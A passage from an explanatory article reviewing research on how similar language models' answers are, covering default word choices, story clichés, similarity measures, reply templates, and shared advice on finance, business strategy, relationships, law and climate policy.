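If the scored model answered cheddar six times, gouda once and halloumi once, its average for cheese would be (6 × 0.42 + 4 + 7) / 8, or about 1.7 bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is the average over all its valid answers in every category.

Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. One way to score high is to give the same less common answer every time. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, partly because it named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times.

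WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at the normal temperature of 1, the fifth-highest score in the census. At temperature 0 it fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model. Its most likely answers are very ordinary, and its unusual ones come from random sampling. Parikh couldn't run this check on every model, because 47 of the 105 showed no drop in variety when temperature 0 was requested, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

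### Shared second choices

When models didn't give the default answer, they often gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrots. Rejecting the first answer may therefore lead to another answer that many models share.

These percentages can come from only a few models, though. If a default makes up 95% of roughly 840 answers, only about 42 remain, and six models repeating themselves could produce all of them. Parikh reports the runner-up figures only for categories where the default made up at least 75% of answers, so they also show little about categories with weaker defaults.

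The default was the answer most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", yet models named it in only 4 of 828 answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in word frequency among the 122 words that models picked freely. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the default would have made up 12% of answers on average, instead of 63%.

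Word frequency still has some influence, since models tended to give more common words more often within a category. But how often people write a word is different from how often they give it as an example. People write about potatoes mostly because they cook and eat them, and training text that names a typical vegetable might favor carrots. Parikh's test doesn't rule out that explanation. In the open models whose training stages Parikh could compare, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift toward the shared defaults, while release date showed no consistent effect across developers.

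### What people name first

The census also includes how often people give the most common human answer, a figure missing from the human comparisons by Wenger and Kenett and by Davey and colleagues. Parikh took it from a 2004 study by the psychologists Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky, in which American undergraduates listed members of familiar categories, and used only the first item on each person's list.

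Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies shared. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of people. Models also rarely gave some answers that were common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it came up in 3 of 828 model answers.

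Countries were the clearest exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. Occupations were the other exception, with "doctor" making up 33% of people's answers and 32% of models'.

Each model answered eight times and each person once, so a model that repeated an answer was counted repeatedly. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a full set of human answers. Models still agreed more than people did. The top answer took 75% of models' votes and 34% of people's, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, so models weren't just giving people's most common answer more often. But 92%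 of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given.

The comparison is still imperfect because the students wrote lists, while the models had to give one word. The students were also a narrow group, undergraduates at American universities in the early 2000s, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. If there were more people than models, the human sample would have included more rare answers. That would raise its effective number but should barely affect the top answer's share.

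The wording of a prompt can also create or remove a default. When asked to "name a gemstone", models mostly answered diamond, sapphire, ruby or emerald, with diamond at 30%. When Parikh used the student study's wording, "a precious stone", diamond rose to 88%. A single prompt can therefore be a misleading measure of how concentrated models' answers are on a subject.

### From one word to longer answers

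The one-word limit could itself push models toward the most obvious answer. To test this, Parikh asked the same questions without it and recorded the first answer to which each reply committed. Most strong defaults survived. Oak took 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free replies, apple went from 83% to 84%, and rose fell from 93% to 85%. (These shares differ slightly from the main results because they come from a separate comparison.)

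Categories of names were an exception. Picasso made up 59% of the one-word answers for a painter, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common in free replies, perhaps because his full name doesn't fit in one word. Individual models' rankings also changed quite a lot between the two formats (correlation 0.58). The group's defaults therefore carry over to free replies better than individual models' scores do.

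A story or a plan contains many choices, whereas a reply to "Name a tree" contains only one, even if the reply is longer. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using five near-identical prompts such as "Write a story." The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, the name "Elias" in 26.5% and "Mara" in 16.7%. At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of them. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

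These words are also far more common in the models' stories than in human fiction. Relative to the total number of words, "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels. The prompts gave the models no subject, so more specific requests might weaken these defaults. However, Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts.

The stories suggest that longer answers also contain defaults, such as repeated choices of name, setting or job. Complete answers can therefore look different even when many of their parts are the same. Suppose a plan requires five separate choices and models pick the default 58% of the time for each, the rate in the census's median category. If the choices were independent, only about 7% of plans would consist entirely of defaults, but two plans would still match on at least a third of their choices on average,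 because both used the default.

Choices within a text usually aren't independent, though. "Keeper" appeared in 48.1% of the stories, nearly as many as "lighthouse", presumably because a lighthouse needs someone to look after it. A default early in a plan, such as starting with a customer survey, could lead to several other defaults, which would make the plans more alike than the calculation that assumes independence suggests.

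## Different wording and shared content

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks several models for a plan because sales have fallen since a supermarket opened nearby. Here are four invented answers:

- Plan A: "Stop competing on everyday bread. Bake celebration cakes to order, which the supermarket doesn't do, and take a deposit for each one."
- Plan B: "Your recovery plan! (1) Drop the standard loaves. (2) Relaunch as a custom cake maker. (3) Ask customers to pay part of the price upfront."
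- Plan C: "Sell coffee and open at 6:30 to catch commuters. Check the takings in March, and if they haven't recovered, renew the lease and refit the shop."
- Plan D: "Sell coffee and open at 6:30 to catch commuters. Check the takings in March, and if they haven't recovered, end the lease and close the shop."

Plans A and B look different, but the owner would do the same thing after reading either one. Plans C and D share nearly every word, but if sales stayed low, the owner would keep the shop under one plan and lose it under the other.

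| Level | Plans A and B | Plans C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | mostly different | mostly the same |
| Layout and tone | different | same |
| Topic | same | same |
| Specific points | same | same except the last |
| Core idea | same (cakes to order) | same (coffee for commuters) |
| Recommended action | same | opposite if sales stay low |

Two studies could therefore look at the same answers and disagree about how similar they are, simply because they measured different levels.

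### Twenty-five measures, 18 models

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured several of these levels separately across 18 models. Fifteen come from five open-weight families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and IBM's Granite), with one release per family from each year between 2024 and 2026 so that the researchers could also compare release years. The other three are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. All are fairly small or cheap because collecting dozens of answers per prompt from the largest models is expensive, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

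The researchers took 300 prompts from Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues' collection of real user requests. They deleted instructions such as "write in bullet points" so that answers would not be alike merely because they followed the same instruction. An AI filter then removed refusals, unfinished answers and off-topic answers. That left 279 prompts with at least 30 usable answers from every model.

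The prompts range from "Write about a pink fluffy alien" to "Tell me about the assembly language of a computer." Good answers to the second would share a lot of content whoever wrote them, so some of the similarity in this study is not a concern.

Four of the 25 measures compare what two answers contain:

- Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity of the two whole answers.
- Sentence matching, which the paper calls InfoMatch, takes each sentence in one answer, finds the most similar sentence in the other and averages those scores. It repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages.
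- BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words that both answers contain.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers, allowing gaps.

Sentence matching combines its two averages with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. If a short answer's sentences all have fairly good matches in a long answer, averaging 0.7, but the long answer's sentences average only 0.5 when matched against the short answer, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.58.

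The other 21 measures describe each answer separately, for example by its length, its mix of nouns and verbs, or its use of headers, and then compare the two descriptions. One of them records only whether an answer begins with a stock phrase such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question", so an answer starting with "Sure!" matches one starting with "Certainly!" on this measure.

### The normalized score N

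A distance of 1,511 characters and a cosine distance of 0.176 can't be compared directly. Qiu and colleagues therefore convert every measure to the same scale:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between answers from the same model, and D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models, both for the same prompt. D_random is calculated from 10,000 pairs of answers drawn from all prompts and models pooled together. N is 1 if different models' answers to the same prompt are, on average, as far apart as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

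For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905. The same calculation gives the other scores below, apart from small rounding differences.

| Measure | Distance within one model | Distance between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
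| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Uses headers or not | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening or not | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". They found this pattern in all six of their prompt categories, from creative writing to requests for information.

The BLEU row is easier to read as overlap, which is 1 minus the distance. The overlap is 0.163 between two answers from the same model, 0.061 between answers from different models, and 0.008 between random pairs. Even a single model doesn't repeat its exact wording much, and the overlap above the random level is about two-thirds lower between different models than within one model.

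Two models agree on whether to use a stock opening in about two-thirds of pairs and differ in 32.4%. N is still low because random pairs differ almost as often, in 35.7% of cases. Opening with "Sure!" seems to be a habit of particular models that the prompt hardly affects. If the prompt had no effect on a habit, N would be near zero however often the models agreed, because nearly all random pairs also come from two different models.

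Embeddings, by contrast, depend heavily on the prompt, because the prompt sets the topic and the topic largely determines the embedding. The gap between 0.905 and 0.115 therefore partly reflects how strongly each measure responds to the prompt, as well as how alike the models are. Qiu and colleagues partly account for this by noting that random pairs are a poor upper limit for measures that don't depend on the prompt, treating N as a relative ranking, and publishing the raw distances next to it.

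### A stricter reference than random answers

The random pairs used as a baseline for the embedding score mostly contain answers about unrelated things, such as a pink alien and assembly language. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would look similar by comparison.

In a harder test, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They identified these pairs by clustering embeddings and, separately, by having an AI model label the ideas, using up to 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat. The pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. But pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt doesn't explain all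 of the similarity.

N changes a lot if such pairs replace the random ones. Keep the published embedding distances, but use an invented reference distance of 0.30, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues' medians imply:

N = (0.30 − 0.176) / (0.30 − 0.101) = 0.124 / 0.199 ≈ 0.62

This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different embedding models, whose scores aren't on the same scale. The thirteen-language study by Davey and colleagues allows a similar calculation with a real reference, human answers to the same prompts. The gap to the human answers was 0.093 for two different models and 0.200 for one model asked twice, which gives an N of about 0.47.

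A stricter reference would probably lower the BLEU score too, since answers to the same prompt share some words even when their ideas differ. The ranking of the measures may well not change, but 0.905 doesn't mean that the answers are 90% the same.

### What readers judged to be similar

Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with three people rating each pair. The raters first scored overall similarity. A day later, they separately scored similarity in meaning and in form (layout, sentence construction and tone).

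Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with judged meaning. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Sentence matching reached 0.606, and even BLEU reached 0.538. Embedding similarity's correlation with judged form was only 0.140, which isn't statistically different from zero. The best predictor of judged form was whether both answers used lists (0.590), and length also predicted it fairly well (0.412).

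In one pair, both answers explain a "linear graph", a row of points joined by lines. The first answer correctly gives each end point one connection, but the second gives every point two, which would make a ring and contradicts the example that follows it. One answer is also several times longer than the other and full of headings. Their embedding similarity is 0.852, while the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

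The advantage of sentence matching over embeddings is plausible but not certain. With only 90 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for sentence matching (0.462 to 0.722) overlaps with the one for embeddings (0.220 to 0.586). The researchers also left out the pairs with the highest and lowest 5% of embedding similarity, and narrowing a measure's range this way tends to lower its correlation with other measures. The raters also agreed less about meaning (0.329) than about form (0.606), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

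Meaning influenced the raters' overall scores more than form did, but form had its own effect. Someone skimming several plans may therefore think they differ more than they do if one is a numbered list and another is a paragraph.

### Errors in both directions

Neither low word overlap nor high embedding similarity between models shows whether their answers differ in ways that matter. Plans A and B would score as very different on BLEU, although the owner would gain almost nothing from the second. The choice between plans C and D matters a great deal, but their embeddings would score as near-duplicates.

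Embeddings are known to miss differences in meaning between similarly worded sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to the way embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear. A statement and its opposite tend to appear in much the same contexts.

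Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% accuracy on a test of numerical details, where guessing would have given 50%. Such a model could fail to distinguish a plan to renew the bakery's lease for one year from a plan to renew it for ten. Sentence matching shares this weakness because it compares sentence embeddings.

Sentence matching is probably the best measure of how much content the 18 models share, since it agreed most closely with the raters' judgments of meaning. Its N of 0.805 supports the claim that the models share a good deal of content despite their different wording. However, this value is lower than the embedding score and depends on the same lenient random pairs.

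### Ideas and methods

Ideas do not correspond neatly to sentences or whole texts. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) splits each idea into its purpose, its mechanism (how it works) and its implementation (the materials or devices it uses). One of its examples for washing clothes with less water uses pressurized carbon dioxide, and another uses very hot pressurized water. They share a mechanism, cleaning with a pressurized fluid, but differ in implementation. Two other examples both use tiny bubbles but have different mechanisms. In one the bubbles stick to dirt and float it away, and in the other ultrasound shakes the bubbles to knock the dirt loose.

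Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to split design ideas into parts, then compared the parts with a formula that gave most weight to mechanisms. To test this method, they asked 12 engineers which of two variants of a design idea was closer to the original. The method matched the engineers' majority choice in 87.1% of 233 cases. Cosine similarity between whole texts matched it in 52.4%, which is about chance.

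That overall figure makes embeddings look worse than they are at recognizing different ideas. When one variant kept the main mechanism and the other kept only the implementation, embeddings agreed with the engineers in 81% of cases. When both variants kept the mechanism and only one changed the implementation, agreement fell to 3%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so a score this low suggests a systematic difference between the variants, which an AI model wrote. Perhaps it reworded the variants that kept every part of the idea more heavily.

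*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion in mathematics, where a problem has one right answer but often several ways to reach it. For each of 80 pairs of correct solutions, people judged whether the two used the same approach. Measures of word overlap and embedding distance sometimes rated two solutions with the same approach as more different than two with different approaches.

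Lee and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that correct solutions to a problem share much of their setup whatever the approach, with a median word overlap of 61%, which hides real differences. The second is that small changes in wording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach appear less similar than solutions with different approaches.

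GPT-5.2 did much better as a judge. It sorted the solutions by approach and agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. Mathematical approaches are probably easier to tell apart than business plans, so GPT-5.2 might do worse at sorting the bakery plans.

### Shared reply templates

Models can also do things in the same order, even when their words and advice differ. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled phrases in replies to people seeking support on Reddit, using ten tactics such as validating feelings, giving advice and telling a personal story. They then looked for recurring sequences of tactics.

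Most of the models' replies followed one template. A reply may start with an expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"). It then restates the person's situation, validates their feelings, perhaps adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information. After that, it alternates between more reassurance and advice.

| Replies | Share that fit the template |
|---|---|
| First study: GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 | 83–90% |
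| First study: 27 paid writers with psychology backgrounds | 40% |
| Second study: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B | 60–83% |
| Second study: highly rated Reddit comments | 6.4% |

The researchers designed the template using data from the first study, so the second study is the fairer test. It used 1,000 posts, and the template still fit most of the replies from all three newer models.

The gap between 83% and 6.4% exaggerates how rigid the models are. The template is quite flexible, allowing seven of the ten tactics and letting several repeat, but it has no place for personal stories, questions or offers of help. About 68% of the Reddit comments included something personal, and a personal story in the wrong place is enough to prevent a match. Models in the first study never claimed personal experience, which is surely a good thing. The researchers also told the models to write 100 to 150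 words as a "peer supporter", while the commenters had no instructions.

The writers in the first study are a closer comparison, and their 40% rate is still less than half the models' rate. Gueorguieva and colleagues couldn't rule out that a few of those writers had used AI. If some did, the true human rate would be lower.

This template concerns layout and tone, so two replies to someone with a cruel manager could both follow it while one recommends talking to the manager and the other recommends finding a new job. Readers also liked the models' replies in the first study, rating them 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. The sameness would bother someone who reads many such replies, or who asks a second model hoping for a different kind of response.

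Models can differ in how often they start with "Sure!" and still follow the same order afterwards, so the finding is consistent with the low N for stock openings.

### Which measure for which level

*MemBubble* (2026) provides the most direct test at the level of recommended action. It has an AI model sort answers into groups, counting two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, plans A and B are equivalent and plans C and D are different, which is what the bakery's owner would want. However, the instructions can conflict, because they treat an answer with added caveats as equivalent but also treat answers as different if the user would act differently. A caveat like "unless you have already signed the lease" can change what the user does.

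| Level | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | BLEU, ROUGE-L or exact matching | counts a paraphrase as new |
| Layout and tone | length, lists, headers, order of tactics | ignores the content |
| Topic | embeddings of whole answers | misses most finer differences |
| Specific points | sentence matching | misses negations and numbers |
| Core idea | labels, or a split into purpose, mechanism and implementation | depends on how finely the labeler divides ideas |
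| Recommended action | asking whether a reader would benefit or act differently | relies on a judge's guess about the reader |

None of these measures shows whether two plans would have the same consequences. Different actions can lead to the same result, as when two routes reach the station at the same time, and one small difference can change the outcome.

Researchers in automated planning, where software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, faced this problem before chatbots were common. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways to compare plans: by their actions, by the causal links between those actions, and by the states of the world the plans produce. Comparing actions requires only the plans, comparing causal links requires a theory of the domain, and comparing states requires a simulator that can run the plans.

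Computer commands are a rare case in which it is easy to test whether differently worded answers are equivalent. According to *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025), two commands with no text in common can give identical results, while changing a single option can give a very different result. Running the commands and having a language model compare the outputs identified equivalent commands with 95% accuracy. Models that only read the commands did about as well as older text-based methods.

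Nobody can run the same bakery under both plan A and plan B and compare the results. An AI model could predict how each plan would turn out, but this would only compare predictions, and if the model wrongly predicted that the town would want custom cakes, the same error would affect both.

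## Shared advice: what models recommend when asked what to do

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and collected 127,918 answers. When asked what to study, the models answered computer science 90% of the time. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund, a low-cost fund that holds shares in all the companies on a list.

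Agreement on advice is harder to interpret than agreement on a metaphor, because some advice really is better than other advice. The models could agree on the index fund for three reasons:

- An index fund may be the best choice for the person asking.
- The models may share a default answer, which they give whatever the person's circumstances are.
- The question may contain too little context. It leaves out the person's age, debts and plans, so every model may be answering for the same typical saver.

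One way to separate these reasons is to change the facts so that the best option changes, and then see whether the advice changes too. Here are three invented people who could all have typed Collier's question:

| Added fact | Sensible advice |
|---|---|
| The money is for retirement in 30 years | index fund |
| The money is for a house deposit in six months | savings account |
| The person owes $10,000 on a credit card at 24% interest | pay off the card |

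A model that still recommends an index fund to the person with credit card debt is giving its default answer regardless of the facts. If all 65 models switch to recommending that the person pay off the card, they still agree with each other, but for a good reason. The original question doesn't distinguish between the three people, so the question itself probably accounts for some of the 98%.

Someone has to decide beforehand which option is best, which is easy for a debt at 24% interest but hard for most business decisions. It also helps to run the test in reverse, by changing a fact that shouldn't matter and checking that the advice stays the same.

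Neely reports that the answers in Collier's experiment changed when the questions included specific details about a person's situation. This suggests that the answers were similar partly because the questions gave little detail, but Neely doesn't say how much the answers changed or whether the models all gave the same new answer.

### Seven business choices

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tried something close to this test on business advice and published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They call the models' preference for fashionable ideas over reasoned solutions "trendslop", a term explained by Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. They ran about 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled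 scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Each time, the model had to choose between two ways of running a company. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven choices:

- differentiation or commodification (offering something distinctive, or competing on low cost)
- augmentation or automation (using technology to help workers, or to do their jobs)
- long term or short term
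- exploration or exploitation (looking for new business, or getting more out of the existing one)
- collaboration or competition
- centralization or decentralization
- radical or incremental change

Almost all the models recommended differentiation. They also nearly always preferred augmentation and favored the long term. They differed notably only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT tended toward exploration and others leaned toward exploitation. Seven models choosing at random between two options would all agree only about once in 64 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for agreement on several choices.

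The researchers also varied the type of company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the request. Some prompts were open questions and others asked for pros and cons. The University of Duisburg-Essen reports that detailed descriptions of the company weakened the models' preferences only modestly. Rogelberg reports that in many cases a strong preference persisted through both rewording and a request for pros and cons. Neither account gives a percentage for these effects, so it's unclear how much a better prompt would help.

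The models' preference for long-term strategies is the best evidence that they give default advice regardless of a company's situation. They recommended these strategies even when short-term measures could decide whether the company survived. Advice based on the facts would have changed in those cases, because a firm that can't pay next month's wages shouldn't start with a ten-year plan.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other choices. Unchanged advice is a mistake only if the change in facts should have affected it. Replacing a start-up with a conglomerate doesn't obviously reverse the right answer on differentiation, since either company might do well by offering something distinctive. The option names may also have influenced the models, because "augmentation" sounds kinder than "automation" and "commodity" has negative connotations. A manager who described the same two options in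 neutral words might get different advice.

A forced choice between two options also differs greatly from an open-ended plan. It doesn't show how strong a preference is, because an adviser who considers the options nearly equal still has to name one and may name the same one every time. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both options, such as differentiation together with low costs. Strategy scholars consider such mixtures risky because they leave a company without clear priorities. The agreement the study measured might therefore appear in a full plan only as greater emphasis on one option, or not at all.

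These accounts also don't compare the models with managers or consultants given the same choices. Levina likens the models to a new MBA graduate or a junior consultant, which suggests that at least some people would choose the same fashionable options.

### Relationship advice that changes too little

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave four fairly cheap models the text of 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe trouble with their partners. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Ministral 8B. Van Nuenen compared their advice with the highest-voted substantial comment on each post.

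One measure, the leave ratio, is based on words and phrases about leaving or staying, and is higher when advice leans toward leaving. Van Nuenen calculated it for all the posts and again for 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used language about leaving. These posts mostly concerned abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 clearest posts |
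|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

All four models leaned more toward leaving when the case was clearer, and each stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the Reddit score. GPT-4.1-nano's score, for example, was 38% of Reddit's on all posts and 43% on the clearest ones. Van Nuenen emphasizes that the gap between the models and Reddit is widest on the clearest posts, and concludes that the models are cautious regardless of the situation. The table supports a milder reading, that the models' advice followed the facts but favored leaving much less than Reddit did.

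Selecting the 153 posts by how often commenters recommended leaving also guarantees a high Reddit score on those posts. Van Nuenen also groups posts by whether the models identified harm in them, which is a fairer selection because it doesn't depend on the comments. The models' leave ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them identified harm and 0.39 on the 891 posts where all four did, compared with 0.64 for the top comments on those 891 posts.

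The lower starting point looks like a shared default, but the comparison group is unusual because Reddit's voting rewards blunt, certain advice. Van Nuenen treats the forum as an extreme example, not a standard for good advice, and a counselor might well recommend leaving less often than the forum. Still, some of the models' answers are hard to defend. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start planning her exit, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling.

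The models also differed a good deal from each other. DeepSeek's leave ratio was about twice Ministral's. When a woman wrote that her boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his apartment, DeepSeek ended its answer with "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano ended by raising the possibility of "reconsidering the relationship altogether". Both answers identified the same problems, but a reader could easily make different plans after reading one rather than the other.

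When van Nuenen had the four models sort the posts into 70 types of problem, all four chose the same type for only 17.8% of posts. This is partly because, with so many types to choose from, one model could label a post "boundary violations" and another "family conflict". The figure measures agreement about the type of problem, not the advice, and the study doesn't report how often two models recommended the same action on the same post.

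### Financial advice that mostly follows the facts

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, varied the facts more systematically. They recruited 1,000 American adults through Prolific and asked each to write prompts describing their finances and seeking advice on spending and investing. Removing AI-written and very vague responses left 952 people.

They then simulated people's financial lives year by year. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a prompt from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the facts in the prompt with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 wrote its advice as ordinary text, and another model turned that text into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated person followed the advice, and the process repeated a year later with updated facts.

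Much of the advice changed in the way economic theory recommends. The recommended share of savings in stocks declined after age 45, and the models advised people who mentioned uncertainty about the economy to save more and hold fewer stocks. They advised nearly everyone to own some stocks, mainly through diversified funds, which fits Collier's finding on index funds. A good explanation for this agreement is that spreading money across many companies is standard advice for most people with long-term savings.

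Other parts of the advice look more like defaults. The model's recommendations clustered at round numbers, and it favored fixed rules for withdrawing money in retirement. After a job loss, it recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to get through it. Some of this came from prompts that gave little detail. A more structured prompt, with full details of the person's finances and a reference to planning over a lifetime, reduced the model's reliance on simple rules and made spending steadier.

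Choukhmane and colleagues also tested the effect of a fact that arguably shouldn't matter, the writer's gender. They took prompts that didn't reveal it and added labels such as "I am a man". The recommended share of stocks was higher when the same prompt had a man's label than when it had a woman's. These labels explained about a third of the difference between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote explained the rest.

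The main results were "quantitatively similar" with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. This is evidence that models from two companies give similar advice to a population on average, though they could still give many individuals different advice.

### Questions that leave out the circumstances

In law, the right answer often depends on what is "reasonable" in the circumstances. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for reasonable amounts in 25 situations without describing the circumstances. One question was how many hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. They put the questions to 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, 20 times each. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half the same questions and the rest for ideal amounts.

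The spread in this table is the median distance between an answer and the group's median, so a spread of 0 means at least half the answers were identical.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
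| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Patel and colleagues list the spreads for 22 questions. Models had the smaller spread on 13, people on 5, and they tied on 4. On immigrant detention, the models' answers varied far more than people's did.

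For the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours. Some places set that period by law, so the models may have reproduced a rule that appeared often in their training data. The answer would be good for a tenant in one of those places but misleading elsewhere. It also ignores facts missing from the question, such as whether the repair is a burst pipe or a dripping tap. Patel and colleagues asked for a number without any reasoning, which left no room for a clarifying question or an explanation that the answer depends on the repair. Their results show strong agreement on questions with missing facts, but not whether adding the facts would reduce that agreement.

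Public policy questions have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for one-sentence solutions to climate change. They worded the request 64 ways, such as asking for the "best" or "most promising" approach, and sampled each wording 50 times. They then sorted the solutions into 48 topics and compared base models with assistants made from them.

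The assistants mentioned renewable energy much more often than the base models did, and political change and alternative economic systems much less often. For the larger assistants, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those for the base models. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 92%, which is 4.6 times as many mentions rather than 45.

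Claude Haiku, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 mostly followed the same pattern as the other assistants, often mentioning a popular topic nearly every time or leaving an unpopular one out entirely. However, they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the others did. In a similar test on poverty and homelessness, assistants favored universal basic income and retraining, and rarely mentioned reforms affecting landlords.

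Peter and colleagues measured how often each topic appeared, not how often two models gave the same answer to the same prompt. Two answers could both mention renewable energy but recommend quite different policies. Asking for one sentence about the best solution also pushes a model toward a single leading option, and renewable energy is a reasonable choice. But a country that already gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower needs different advice from one that burns coal, and the prompts didn't specify a country.

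Longer lists of suggestions don't seem to remove the shared pattern. For *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 81 short design briefs and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. Twenty-six briefs asked for strategies and 14 for procedures, so these are closer to requests for plans than most creativity tests are. Examples include messages for a political campaign and ways to promote diversity at a university. The models' lists averaged between 9 and 20 ideas, each at most two sentences long.

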